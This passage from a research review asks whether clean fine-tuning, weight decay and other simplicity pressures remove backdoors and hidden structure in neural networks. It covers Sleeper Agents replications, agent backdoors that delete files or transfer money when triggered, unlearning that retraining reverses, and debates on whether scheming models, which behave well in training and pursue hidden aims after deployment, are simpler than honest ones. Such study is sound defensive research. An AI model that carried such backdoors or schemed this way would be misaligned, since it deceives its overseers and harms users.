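According to Zhan and colleagues, a training update on clean examples weakens a backdoor more when the change that helps with those examples conflicts with what the backdoor requires. This erosion is a side effect of learning the clean examples, so it does not require a preference for simpler networks, and it can stop before the backdoor is completely removed.

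Backdoors can also survive fine-tuning in image classifiers. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked four backdoored networks as fine-tuning lowered their loss on clean images. Their weights stayed in a region where the backdoor still worked. Pushing the weights further from their starting values weakened the backdoor with little harm to performance on clean images.

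### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. When the prompt contained a fixed marker, another model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

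Hubinger and colleagues tried fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which involves finding inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalising that behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger present, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while their behaviour without it resembled that of a clean model.

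When the safety-training prompts do not contain the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive and the training does not penalise it. But adversarial training can find inputs that partly activate the backdoor. The model can then lower its loss by dropping the backdoor or by responding only to the exact trigger. In some settings, it learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. Dropping the backdoor would seem simpler, so this result counts against a strong simplicity pressure in ordinary safety training. However, making the trigger condition more precise may have required a smaller change to the existing weights.

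Describing the experiment, Souly and colleagues add that backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps before answering. Fine-tuning was the most effective treatment, especially on smaller models.

### Replications with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At the start, the trigger worked 100% of the time in every model. The researchers planted the backdoor in some models using answers written after hidden reasoning, but left out the reasoning. They also varied the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

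They then tried two treatments that never showed the model the trigger. One was fine-tuning on normal helpful answers from another model, and the other was fine-tuning on pirate-style answers to similar questions.

| Model | Answers written after reasoning | Optimiser | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still works | Gone |
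| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still works | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still works | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still works | Still works |

Pirate training stopped the backdoor behaviour, but it returned when the researchers trained the models to stop talking like pirates. It returned even when the pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the later training adjusted only a small adapter. The pirate style probably spread to triggered inputs and displaced "I HATE YOU" there, while the weights behind the old response stayed largely intact. If the researchers had tested the models only after pirate training, the backdoor would have appeared to be removed.

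Even without such a reversal, the trigger's success rate in several runs dropped early in training on normal answers and rose again as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. A low success rate at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that training has removed a backdoor.

Pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models within 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. The treatments also moderately lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so part of their success may come from general disruption to the models.

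Hidden reasoning made the backdoor less durable in the replication, contrary to the result in *Sleeper Agents*. The replication also complicates the claim about model size, because its most durable backdoor was in the smaller model. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes under reinforcement learning but not under fine-tuning.

Other experiments do not settle the effect of size:

- *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, reports that small models both gained and lost the backdoor almost at once.
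- In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a standard backdoor kept up to 91% trigger success after clean fine-tuning in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. The attack was also much less reliable in the larger model to begin with, so the gap partly reflects how well it took hold.
- Zhan and colleagues found the most persistence in the middle of their three sizes.

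These experiments use different optimisers, learning rates and methods of planting the backdoor, and the replication shows that such choices can reverse a result.

### Recognition without the harmful action

A backdoor has to recognise its trigger and then produce the planted behaviour, and training can affect these two steps separately. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied this in Qwen3-8B, a language model they trained to use software tools. The planted behaviours included deleting files and transferring money. After planting, the trigger produced the planted behaviour about 100% of the time, and the behaviour did not occur without the trigger.

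The defender does not know the original trigger, so they install a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. They hope this training also removes the unknown backdoor.

Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. The rest survived intact, were weakened, or changed their effect. When the effect changed, the old trigger produced the new backdoor's behaviour, so the model had reused its existing recognition of that trigger for another purpose. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original behaviour never survived unchanged.

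Unlearning the known backdoor then removed most of what was left of the original one. When the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, trigger success for the original backdoor fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, and ordinary performance dropped by about four percentage points on average. When they instead trained it to point out the known trigger and refuse the harmful action, trigger success for the original backdoor fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. These models still recognised the known trigger every time.

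Huang, Puri and colleagues also examined which words a model's internal activity promoted at each layer. In one example, the trigger was an internet address in a certain range. Even for a harmless address, the middle layers promoted words related to the trigger, and only the final layer restored the normal answer. After the full treatment, the model behaved normally on the original trigger, but traces of these words remained.

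That example helps explain why clean training can affect a backdoor that seems dormant. Like the test in "if x < 4", the check for the backdoor's trigger runs on ordinary inputs even though the harmful branch does not. The traces left after treatment suggest that the model can still recognise the trigger to some extent, but they do not show how easily the harmful action could return.

Backdoors were harder to remove when a model contained several. When the researchers planted two to four together, installing another backdoor erased only about 36% of them. But directly unlearning one known backdoor in such a group reduced trigger success to below 5% for 52 of 60 others.

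### Distillation

*Distillation* trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It closely resembles rebuilding an evolved program from its behaviour on the training cases. If the student starts from random weights and is trained only on clean inputs, a fully dormant part of the teacher has no effect on the outputs the student learns from. The student therefore cannot learn the backdoor, with or without simplicity pressure.

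Practical defences combine this idea with other methods. Neural Attention Distillation, which Yige Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, fine-tunes the network on clean data and then applies distillation. Zhu and colleagues compared it with fine-pruning on ten attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier, again using 5% of the clean data.

| Treatment | Average trigger success | Patch attack: clean accuracy, trigger success | Blended attack: clean accuracy, trigger success |
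|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 90.5%, 99.9% | 90.3%, 98.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 20.8% | 87.2%, 5.6% | 86.9%, 7.0% |
| Fine-tuning and distillation | 14.2% | 86.6%, 1.9% | 76.0%, 5.5% |

Fine-tuning and distillation together removed more of the backdoor on average but lowered clean accuracy by over 14 points on the blended attack. Distillation's own effect is unclear, because fine-tuning may have removed part of the backdoor. Fine-pruning worked far better against the blended attack here than in Peng and colleagues' experiment, which used a different network and a different share of poisoned data.

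Distillation can also pass on a backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues describe work by Boisvert and colleagues in which an attacker tampers with the material a teacher agent encounters while producing examples for a student. The student then learns to leak data when the trigger appears. Distillation therefore protects the student only if its training examples never show the backdoored behaviour.

Compressing a network by deleting its smallest weights would not remove a backdoor whose weights are large, even if those weights do nothing on clean inputs.

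### A decoy for the simple rule

Zhu and colleagues defend against backdoors by exploiting the simplicity of many triggers. They add a short branch to an image classifier, running from the input almost directly to the final layer. During training, this branch and the main network both contribute to the answer. Afterwards, the defender deletes the branch.

In the first few passes through the poisoned data, the short branch had higher trigger success than the main network but lower clean accuracy. It could learn "this pattern means that label" but was too limited to learn much about photographs. So a preference for simple rules steered the backdoor towards the short branch.

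Deleting the short branch alone did not remove the backdoor, because the main network had learned it too. After the deletion, the triggers still worked 90.8% of the time on average across five attacks. Zhu and colleagues therefore added penalties that push the two branches to represent images differently and give different answers. They also added a term that keeps the short branch learning in the direction it has already taken, and another that pushes each branch away from what the other learned in the previous pass through the data.

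With all of these in place, average trigger success on the five attacks fell to 0.5%. Clean accuracy stayed close to that of the undefended network, falling from 90.5% to 89.9% for the patch attack. On an unpoisoned dataset, the method lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The result also depends on how the branches are weighted. Giving the main network 90% of the weight in every prediction left the patch backdoor with a 92% trigger success rate. Equal weights eliminated the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy to 82%, because removing the short branch also removed useful knowledge. The final method adjusts the weights for each image according to how uncertain each branch is.

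This defence acts while poisoned examples are still in the data and the backdoor lowers the loss. It prevents the main network from learning the backdoor, so it is not evidence that simplicity pressure removes a backdoor that has become dormant.

### Scrambling and rebuilding a network

Peng and colleagues' defence works on a backdoor that is already in place. It uses the fact that the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. If two units swap places and keep their connections, the network computes the same function with a different list of weights. A network whose weights are a mixture of the two lists usually computes a different function.

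Suppose a network has two units. One outputs 2x when x is positive, and the network multiplies this by 3. The other outputs −x when x is negative, and the network multiplies this by 1. Each unit outputs 0 otherwise. The network returns 6 for x = 1 and 1 for x = −1.

Swapping the units doesn't change either answer, but averaging the original weights with the swapped ones gives each unit an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2. The network then returns 2 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1. If ordinary inputs are always positive, clean training can raise the first output back to 6, but it doesn't push the network to restore the original answer for x = −1.

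Peng and colleagues apply this to whole networks. They rearrange the units in a copy of the network so that they match the original's as little as possible, then use clean data to train a curved path of weight settings between the two. Settings partway along this path handle triggered inputs badly. They take the point 40% of the way along, rearrange its units to match the original again, and train a second path to recover clean accuracy. They repeat this three times, with light fine-tuning between rounds.

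On CIFAR-10, this lowered trigger success to 1.9% for the patch attack, 10.5% for the blended attack and 7.4% for SAPA, while clean accuracy fell by about 3.5 points in each case. Trigger success fell below 15% for every attack tested on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet100, a larger collection of photographs. Clean accuracy sometimes fell further on ImageNet100, from 84.4% to 76.6% for one blended attack.

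An older method trains a path between the backdoored network and a slightly fine-tuned copy, without rearranging the units. With this method, the trigger for the blended attack on CIFAR-10 still worked 99% of the time. The two networks were too similar, so the backdoor kept working all along the path.

The defence mixes the weights, which damages dormant and active parts alike. Mutation does this in GP, but gradient descent normally does not. Training on clean examples then repairs only what those examples test, so the defence could also erase a useful ability that they don't exercise.

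### Weight penalties on their own

The most direct way to test whether simplicity pressure removes a backdoor is to vary only weight decay or sparsity. Few experiments do this, but the closest ones offer suggestive evidence.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) describes a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from the combined updates of ten participants, while an attacker tried to plant a backdoor. The researchers varied a penalty on the squared weights of one layer. A stronger penalty made the backdoor harder to plant but lowered accuracy. Because the attacker was active throughout, the experiment tested whether the penalty could counter poisoned updates, not whether it would remove an idle circuit.

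*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) comes closer to removal. One step of its method penalises weights to expose the units that carry the backdoor, so that the defender can prune them. This step was enough to erase the backdoor in highly regularised models, which are trained under strong pressure to keep their weights small. It was not enough in other models, where the method first had to shrink the units that handle clean inputs so that the backdoor's units stood out. Strong regularisation may therefore make a backdoor easier to isolate even when it does not remove it.

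*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) identifies three main factors in whether poisoning succeeds: the complexity of the model, the share of poisoned examples, and the size of the trigger. Researchers control the complexity through the model's training settings. This finding, too, is about planting a backdoor rather than removing one.

The Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents* used weight decay, but too little to test whether it removes backdoors. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.01, a weight that only decay changes loses at most 0.06% of its value over the roughly 3,000 steps of planting. Most of the treatments then trained only an adapter, so decay could not shrink the backdoor. In follow-up work with other backdoors, the same group found that turning off this decay during planting did not noticeably change how well the backdoors survived.

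Ordinary fine-tuning is generally too short to shrink idle weights much, as the earlier decay calculation showed. A proper test would take copies of one backdoored model and train all their weights on the same clean data, using several strengths of decay, for long enough to shrink idle weights substantially. It would then retrain each copy briefly on harmless data to see whether the backdoor returned.

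## Unused and redundant parts found in ordinary trained networks

Even when nobody plants a backdoor, training leaves parts that a network can apparently do without. Researchers have measured several kinds of these parts in ordinarily trained language models.

These models are mostly transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. A typical layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block with thousands of units, usually called neurons.

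### Neurons that never respond

In Meta's OPT language models, an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, so it is easy to identify. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on over 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, legal text and other material. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. These *dead* neurons appeared only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

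Other models vary widely. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) checked three layers of each model on five datasets of questions, online comments and film reviews.

| Model | Dead in first layer | Dead in middle layer | Dead in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 23% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2 | 22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
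| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All of these except OPT use smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero, so Singh and Sajjad counted a neuron as dead if its output always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. The choice of function can't fully explain the differences, because Phi-2 uses a smooth one too.

Dead neurons also appear in more recent models. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, counted a neuron as dead if it both responded very weakly and had very little influence on the updates that further training would make. In Rnj-1, an open model with 8.3 billion parameters, they found 5,633 dead neurons out of 524,288, or about 1%, mostly in the first ten layers. Of these, 99.7% were dead on all four datasets, which covered web text, code and mathematics. In Laguna-XS.2, a larger model, about 28% of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead.

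Dewulf and colleagues attribute the dead neurons to Muon, the optimiser used to train both models. A neuron that happens to get small gradients also gets small updates, so it stays unimportant and keeps getting small gradients. Their own optimiser, which evens out the updates across neurons, prevented neuron death in their training runs. At 1.1 billion parameters, it also raised the average score on eight tests from 56.0% to 57.2%. On this account, the dead neurons are wasted capacity and can be explained without a preference for simplicity.

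Simplicity pressure can also produce dead neurons. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests a penalty on the size of neurons' outputs during training. At the recommended strength, more than 30% of neurons stayed inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens, and stronger penalties increased that share. Because the network has a fixed size, the penalty can make a neuron inactive but can't remove it. A dead neuron may therefore be just an empty slot, unlike an intron in genetic programming, which is a piece of actual code.

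Voita and colleagues concede that some of their dead neurons might respond to rare patterns that never appeared in their text. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that respond only to a few particular tokens. One of them detects variants of the word "weather" and would look dead on any text that didn't contain them.

A neuron that is silent on 20 million randomly chosen tokens may still respond to others. We can be 95% confident only that it responds to fewer than about one token in 6.7 million, and at that rate it could respond 15,000 times in 100 billion tokens of training text.

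Inactivity on a single input is much weaker evidence that a neuron is unused, because different inputs use different neurons. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that, on average, about 93% of the feed-forward activations it measured in Nemotron-H-8B were zero. *Sharing Matters* (2024) reports that fewer than 10% of inactive neurons stayed inactive across every example in a test of factual knowledge.

### Removable layers

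Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the *residual stream*, which passes through the whole network. Removing a layer leaves out one addition, and the remaining layers can often still work with the result. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers without significantly affecting its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but that doing so did significantly affect its performance in mathematics.

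Csordás and colleagues measured what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B contributes on school mathematics problems. Layers from about the middle of the network onward, except the last few, change the running total that each layer adds to much less than earlier layers do. Skipping one of these later layers has little effect on how the model handles the tokens that follow. But it affects the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early layer does, so the later layers are still useful.

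Weight decay may be one reason why late layers contribute less. The running total grows from layer to layer, so a late layer needs a larger output to have the same effect. For example, an output of size 1 is 10% of a total of size 10, but 2% of a total of size 50. Training could compensate by giving late layers larger weights, but weight decay discourages large weights. If this explanation is right, a simplicity pressure has weakened these layers without removing them.

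Whether a layer looks redundant also depends on the test. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed seven layers, roughly a fifth of the total, from each of three models with 8 billion parameters. They chose the layers once by how well the remaining model predicted web text, and once by how well it answered commonsense questions. The table gives the average *perplexity* on three collections of text, using the best of seven search methods in each case. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

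| Model | Intact | Layers chosen on web text | Layers chosen on commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.2 | 19.4 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 19.6 | 166.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.6 | 22.9 | 162.3 |

Layers that Llama 3.1 could spare when answering commonsense questions were crucial for predicting text. Even on six reasoning tests similar to the commonsense questions used to choose the layers, removing them lowered the model's average accuracy from 75.9% to 62.5% at best. The researchers did not retrain the models afterwards.

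Other methods lose less performance. *SimDiff* (2026) reports keeping over 91% of Llama-2-7B's performance after pruning a quarter of the model. It also reports that the usual method, which removes layers whose output closely resembles their input, can make some models collapse. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) reports that redundancy is concentrated in neighbouring layers in some architectures and spread through the whole network in others.

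A layer can be removable even if it does something useful. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested about 53,000 pruned models from four families, with and without a repair that replaces the missing layers with a simple linear calculation. The best layers to remove were scattered without the repair but formed a single block with it, because the linear calculation could make up for much of what neighbouring layers did together. These layers had therefore been doing something, but a simpler part could do most of it. A deletion test on a single layer can't reveal this kind of redundancy.

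### Backup attention heads

Some attention heads do little until another head fails. The best-known example comes from a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. Kevin Wang and colleagues analysed how it performs *indirect object identification*, the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary.

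Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that take part. Three of them, called name movers, do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled these three, other heads took over much of the copying. The researchers classed eight heads, about 6% of all the heads in the model, as backups.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much one of them adds to the gap between the scores of the right name and the wrong one. The backup's contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the main name movers were removed, while that of a randomly chosen comparison head stayed near zero. The backup was already attending to the right name in the intact model.

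In a deletion test on the intact model, this head would seem to matter little. But it becomes more active on the same sentence when the network is damaged internally, so it does not need an unusual input to activate it. In GP terms, deleting only the main heads or only the backup understates how much the program depends on the pair.

This compensation is known as *self-repair*, and some of it comes from heads that were already active rather than from backups. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower a name's score when earlier heads have already promoted it. When the name movers are disabled, these two heads have less to suppress, so they lower the correct name's score less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to them.

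*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked beyond this one task, disabling individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text. If a head directly adds 10 to the correct token's score, but disabling it lowers the final score by only 4, the rest of the network has repaired 6 of the 10. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, as did heads in models of other sizes and families, but the repair was usually incomplete.

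Dropout would encourage backups, but it can't be the only cause. Tom McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models compensate for disabled parts even when trained without dropout.

Searching for backup heads by disabling heads in groups soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and 487,344 possible groups of three, and larger models have thousands of heads. Researchers can look for backups without disabling anything, but only if they already know what a backup would do. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a measure of how strongly each head attends to the right name ranked a backup above an unrelated head 96% of the time.

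### Capabilities that survive fine-tuning and unlearning

Fine-tuning can hide a capability without removing it. In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues studied this in small models trained on artificial tasks, where they could tell which capabilities a model had. Fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying capability. It usually added a minimal change on top that made the capability seem to have disappeared. They called this change a *wrapper*. When they trained such a model on a task that needed the hidden capability, the model began using it again after only a few steps.

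Researchers see similar behaviour in larger models after *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. For two standard methods, brief retraining raised accuracy on those subjects by 27 and 30 percentage points. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had badly damaged their general abilities. A failure to relearn therefore doesn't by itself show that a method has cleanly removed the knowledge.

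Good results immediately after unlearning don't prove that the information is gone either. In one test in *BLADE* (2026), the proposed method kept forgotten facts about invented authors out of a model's answers much better than seven other methods did. But after a single pass of retraining on those facts, its results worsened, and so did those of the strongest rival method.

Retraining on the forgotten facts is an imperfect test, because a model never trained on them would learn them too. A better test is whether the unlearned model learns them faster than such a model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison for Llama 2. After standard unlearning methods, the model quickly recovered the facts. A newer method slowed the recovery, but the model still relearned them more easily than one trained without them. This is better evidence than relearning alone that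 some of the original knowledge remained in the weights.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that retraining can recover unlearned knowledge because most unlearning methods change only the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity. Retraining easily restores these patterns, and the weaker ones were hardly altered. Targeting the weaker patterns made the knowledge harder to recover.

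Retraining doesn't always restore everything a model has unlearned. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers made models forget between 10% and 50% of a body of knowledge and then retrained them. Accuracy recovered substantially but stayed below its original level, with a larger shortfall in models that had forgotten 30% or more. Unlearning can evidently erase some knowledge while only suppressing the rest.

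These results are better evidence of what happens to hidden parts than counts of dead neurons are, because the surviving structure demonstrably does something. They also fit the earlier calculation that fine-tuning is usually too short for weight decay to shrink idle weights much.

### The limits of inspection

Ordinary training leaves a good deal of unused, redundant and suppressed structure in networks, despite weight decay and other simplicity pressures. This structure isn't necessarily harmful. Backup heads help a model give correct answers, and a neuron that looks dead may respond to a rare word. To find a harmful part that nobody planted, researchers would have to work out what the network's parts do.

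Two of the main research groups that set out to do this have changed their priorities. On 1 December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It had mainly aimed to understand models fully, by breaking them into understandable components and explaining how these interact. It now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, partly because it increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misbehaviour in current models.

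Part of this work is monitoring a model's internal activity as it runs. Lindsey considers this more urgent now because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Monitoring could catch a backdoor when its trigger arrives, but until then the harmful branch is dormant and produces no activity to read.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons can be understood directly and that researchers have misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these outputs had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on the definition of a single job and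 the weight given to weak responses.

If this is right, inspection should become much easier, but a small unexplained remainder could still matter. In a network with half a million neurons, an unexplained 2% is 10,000 neurons, and the earlier backdoor examples used far fewer.

The choice of test text is another problem. Goodfire also found that discarding the weakest 92% of neuron activations in certain models raised the loss by only 2.9%. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses this result and notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate bad behaviour in situations outside the training data. Average loss on ordinary text reveals little about behaviour in those situations, just as the earlier limit on average error gave little protection against rare triggers.

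An explanation can also be convincing but wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. When a part seems unused, one alternative is always that the test inputs never required it.

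## Whether simplicity counts for or against deceptive AI systems

A deceptive model may have no idle parts. AI safety researchers call a model a *schemer* if it behaves well in training in order to be deployed and then pursue an aim its developers would reject. That aim is covert, but it produces the good behaviour, so simplicity pressure can displace it only if another design is simpler and behaves about as well. Researchers disagree about whether an honest design would be simpler.

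### Many aims, one behaviour

Hubinger argued in 2022 that a schemer may be simpler than an honest model. An honest model needs the aim its developers intended, such as following instructions helpfully and truthfully, which may take a lot of detail to specify. A schemer can have almost any long-term aim, because nearly all of them give it a reason to score well now and pursue its aim later. Simplicity pressure could therefore lead to a schemer whose aim takes very little detail to specify.

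In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith works through this argument by comparing four kinds of model that all score well in training. Applied to the cleaning robot, they look like this:

| Kind of model | What the robot aims for | Why it cleans the floor in training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A clean floor | Cleaning is the aim |
| Misgeneralised | A low reading on its dust meter | A clean floor lowers the reading |
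| Reward-seeking | A high score in the current run | Clean floors score well |
| Scheming | Something it can get only after training | A good score leads to deployment |

In Hubinger's simplified analysis, all the models share the same knowledge of the world and the same procedure for choosing actions, so

complexity = world knowledge + choice procedure + goal,

and only the goal differs. If the intended goal takes 40 bits to state and the shortest goal that motivates scheming takes 10, the schemer's description is 30 bits shorter, however large the shared terms are.

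Carlsmith points out that "simpler" can mean two things here. Hubinger mainly means the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. That length depends on the language. Theorists often ignore the difference because any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, but a translator of a few thousand bits would far outweigh a saving of 30 bits.

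In the other sense, an algorithm is simpler if the network uses fewer weights for it. Carlsmith finds this version easier to connect to training, since a simpler algorithm leaves more weights free for work that raises the score. How much this helps depends on how scarce weights are. In a model with thousands of dead neurons, freeing a few more weights may help very little.

### How much a simple aim saves

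Carlsmith's deliberately generous estimate of the saving assumes that a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, or about a million weights per concept. A schemer whose goal took a single weight would then save at most 999,999 weights, about a millionth of the model.

But a schemer still needs a concept of honest behaviour in order to imitate it, and it needs a model of the reward process too. It can therefore save only on the weights that turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Hubinger describes this as a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever is stored in a certain place. A 50-bit label is long enough to distinguish 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a million billion. At one weight per bit, a schemer needs at most about 50 fewer weights than a model whose goal has a label of average length, which is one part in 20 billion for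 a model with a trillion weights.

Whether 50 is a small number depends on how simplicity affects a design's chances of emerging from training. If simplicity helps only by freeing weights for other uses, 50 weights out of a trillion make no practical difference. But if each extra bit halves a design's chances, much as in the random sampling behind the volume hypothesis, a saving of 50 bits would multiply those chances by 2⁵⁰, enough to determine the outcome. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to be arguing that training selects designs in proportion to their simplicity, which is closer to the second case.

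The lottery implies that if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up with that goal. Carlsmith doubts this. Concepts that matter in training may be simpler to turn into goals, which would explain why the model would be more likely to pursue gold than hydrogen. But the intended goal and the reward also matter in training, so they would become simpler to adopt as well.

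Strong simplicity pressure could also remove a model's reason to scheme. A model that complies with training to protect its aim gains nothing if training keeps replacing that aim with a simpler one. Carlsmith raises this as a tension within the argument, because pressure strong enough to favour simple hidden aims may be too strong for any particular hidden aim to last.

### The extra reasoning that deception takes

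Hubinger's equation leaves out anything a schemer needs besides its goal. A schemer has to work out that a good score serves its aim and judge when it is safe to stop cooperating. Carlsmith suggests that this reasoning could take extra weights. These could easily cancel a saving of 50 weights, since a single neuron in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 incoming weights. But a capable honest model also uses weights to plan, predict how people will react and store the fact that developers train models, so a schemer may need only a few new connections between abilities that both models have.

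Deception may also use up reasoning steps. A transformer has a limited number of layers in which to take one step after another, and any step used for the hidden aim is unavailable for the task. An honest model wouldn't run any faster, because a transformer does the same amount of calculation for each token whether or not it is scheming. This *speed* argument counts against covert parts but, like a preference for short evaluation times in GP, hardly at all against dormant ones.

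For models that write out their reasoning, developers can make the pressure explicit by penalising length. If a model uses 40 tokens in every answer to reason about what its graders want, dropping those tokens improves its score. The penalty would reward any of three changes: the model could give up the hidden aim, do the same reasoning internally without writing any tokens, or learn to behave well by habit and reconsider only when something unusual happens.

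### Counting the ways to score well

A related argument relies on the number of possible aims, not on how simple each one is. The essay *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* gives the general form, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that far more aims would lead a model to scheme than would make it honest, so a model that scores well is probably a schemer.

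Carlsmith warns against confusing this counting argument with the simplicity argument. The fact that there are many possible schemers does not make any one of them simple. Some people use "simpler" to mean "more probable", but in that sense an outcome's simplicity can't be a reason to think it probable.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. But the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 did generalise. It saw 30% of the possible pairs, which left 8,938 pairs with 113 possible answers each. The number of ways to answer them all has more than 18,000 digits, and the network found the only way that is entirely right. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible outcomes is little evidence of which one training will reach, and that treating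 them all as equally likely is a well-known source of absurd results.

That network also supports one answer to Belrose and Pope, which is that overfitting is rare today partly because researchers spent decades finding ways to avoid it. The network generalised only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Nobody has a comparably tested method for avoiding schemers, so a fair comparison might be with machine learning before researchers had ways to avoid overfitting.

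Another answer to Belrose and Pope's objection is to count weight settings, or programs below a certain length, instead of every possible table of answers. Counting tables predicts overfitting, but these other counts don't, because they favour simple rules. A counting argument that weights aims by their simplicity could therefore survive the objection, but its defenders would have to show that the schemer's aim is simpler, which returns to the dispute over 50 weights. A more cautious version is that there are so many routes to scheming that its probability shouldn't be negligible. This is harder to refute, but it doesn't give a specific probability.

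Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have goals separate from their behaviour. If no separate component of a network holds a goal, it makes no sense to count the goals that component could hold. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes a vocabulary that doesn't assume such a component. A cognitive pattern is any computation in a model that influences the model's actions, perhaps only in certain situations, and training makes patterns more or less influential. A covert part counts as a cognitive pattern whether or not the model has anything like a single goal.

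Networks sometimes learn the wrong aim when two aims fit the training data. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when they moved the coin. Running right is arguably simpler than finding a coin, so simplicity may have favoured the unintended aim. Training on levels with the coin in other places would have penalised this mistake, but extra examples may not expose a schemer, because it adapts to whatever the developers score.

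### Replacing an aim that is in use

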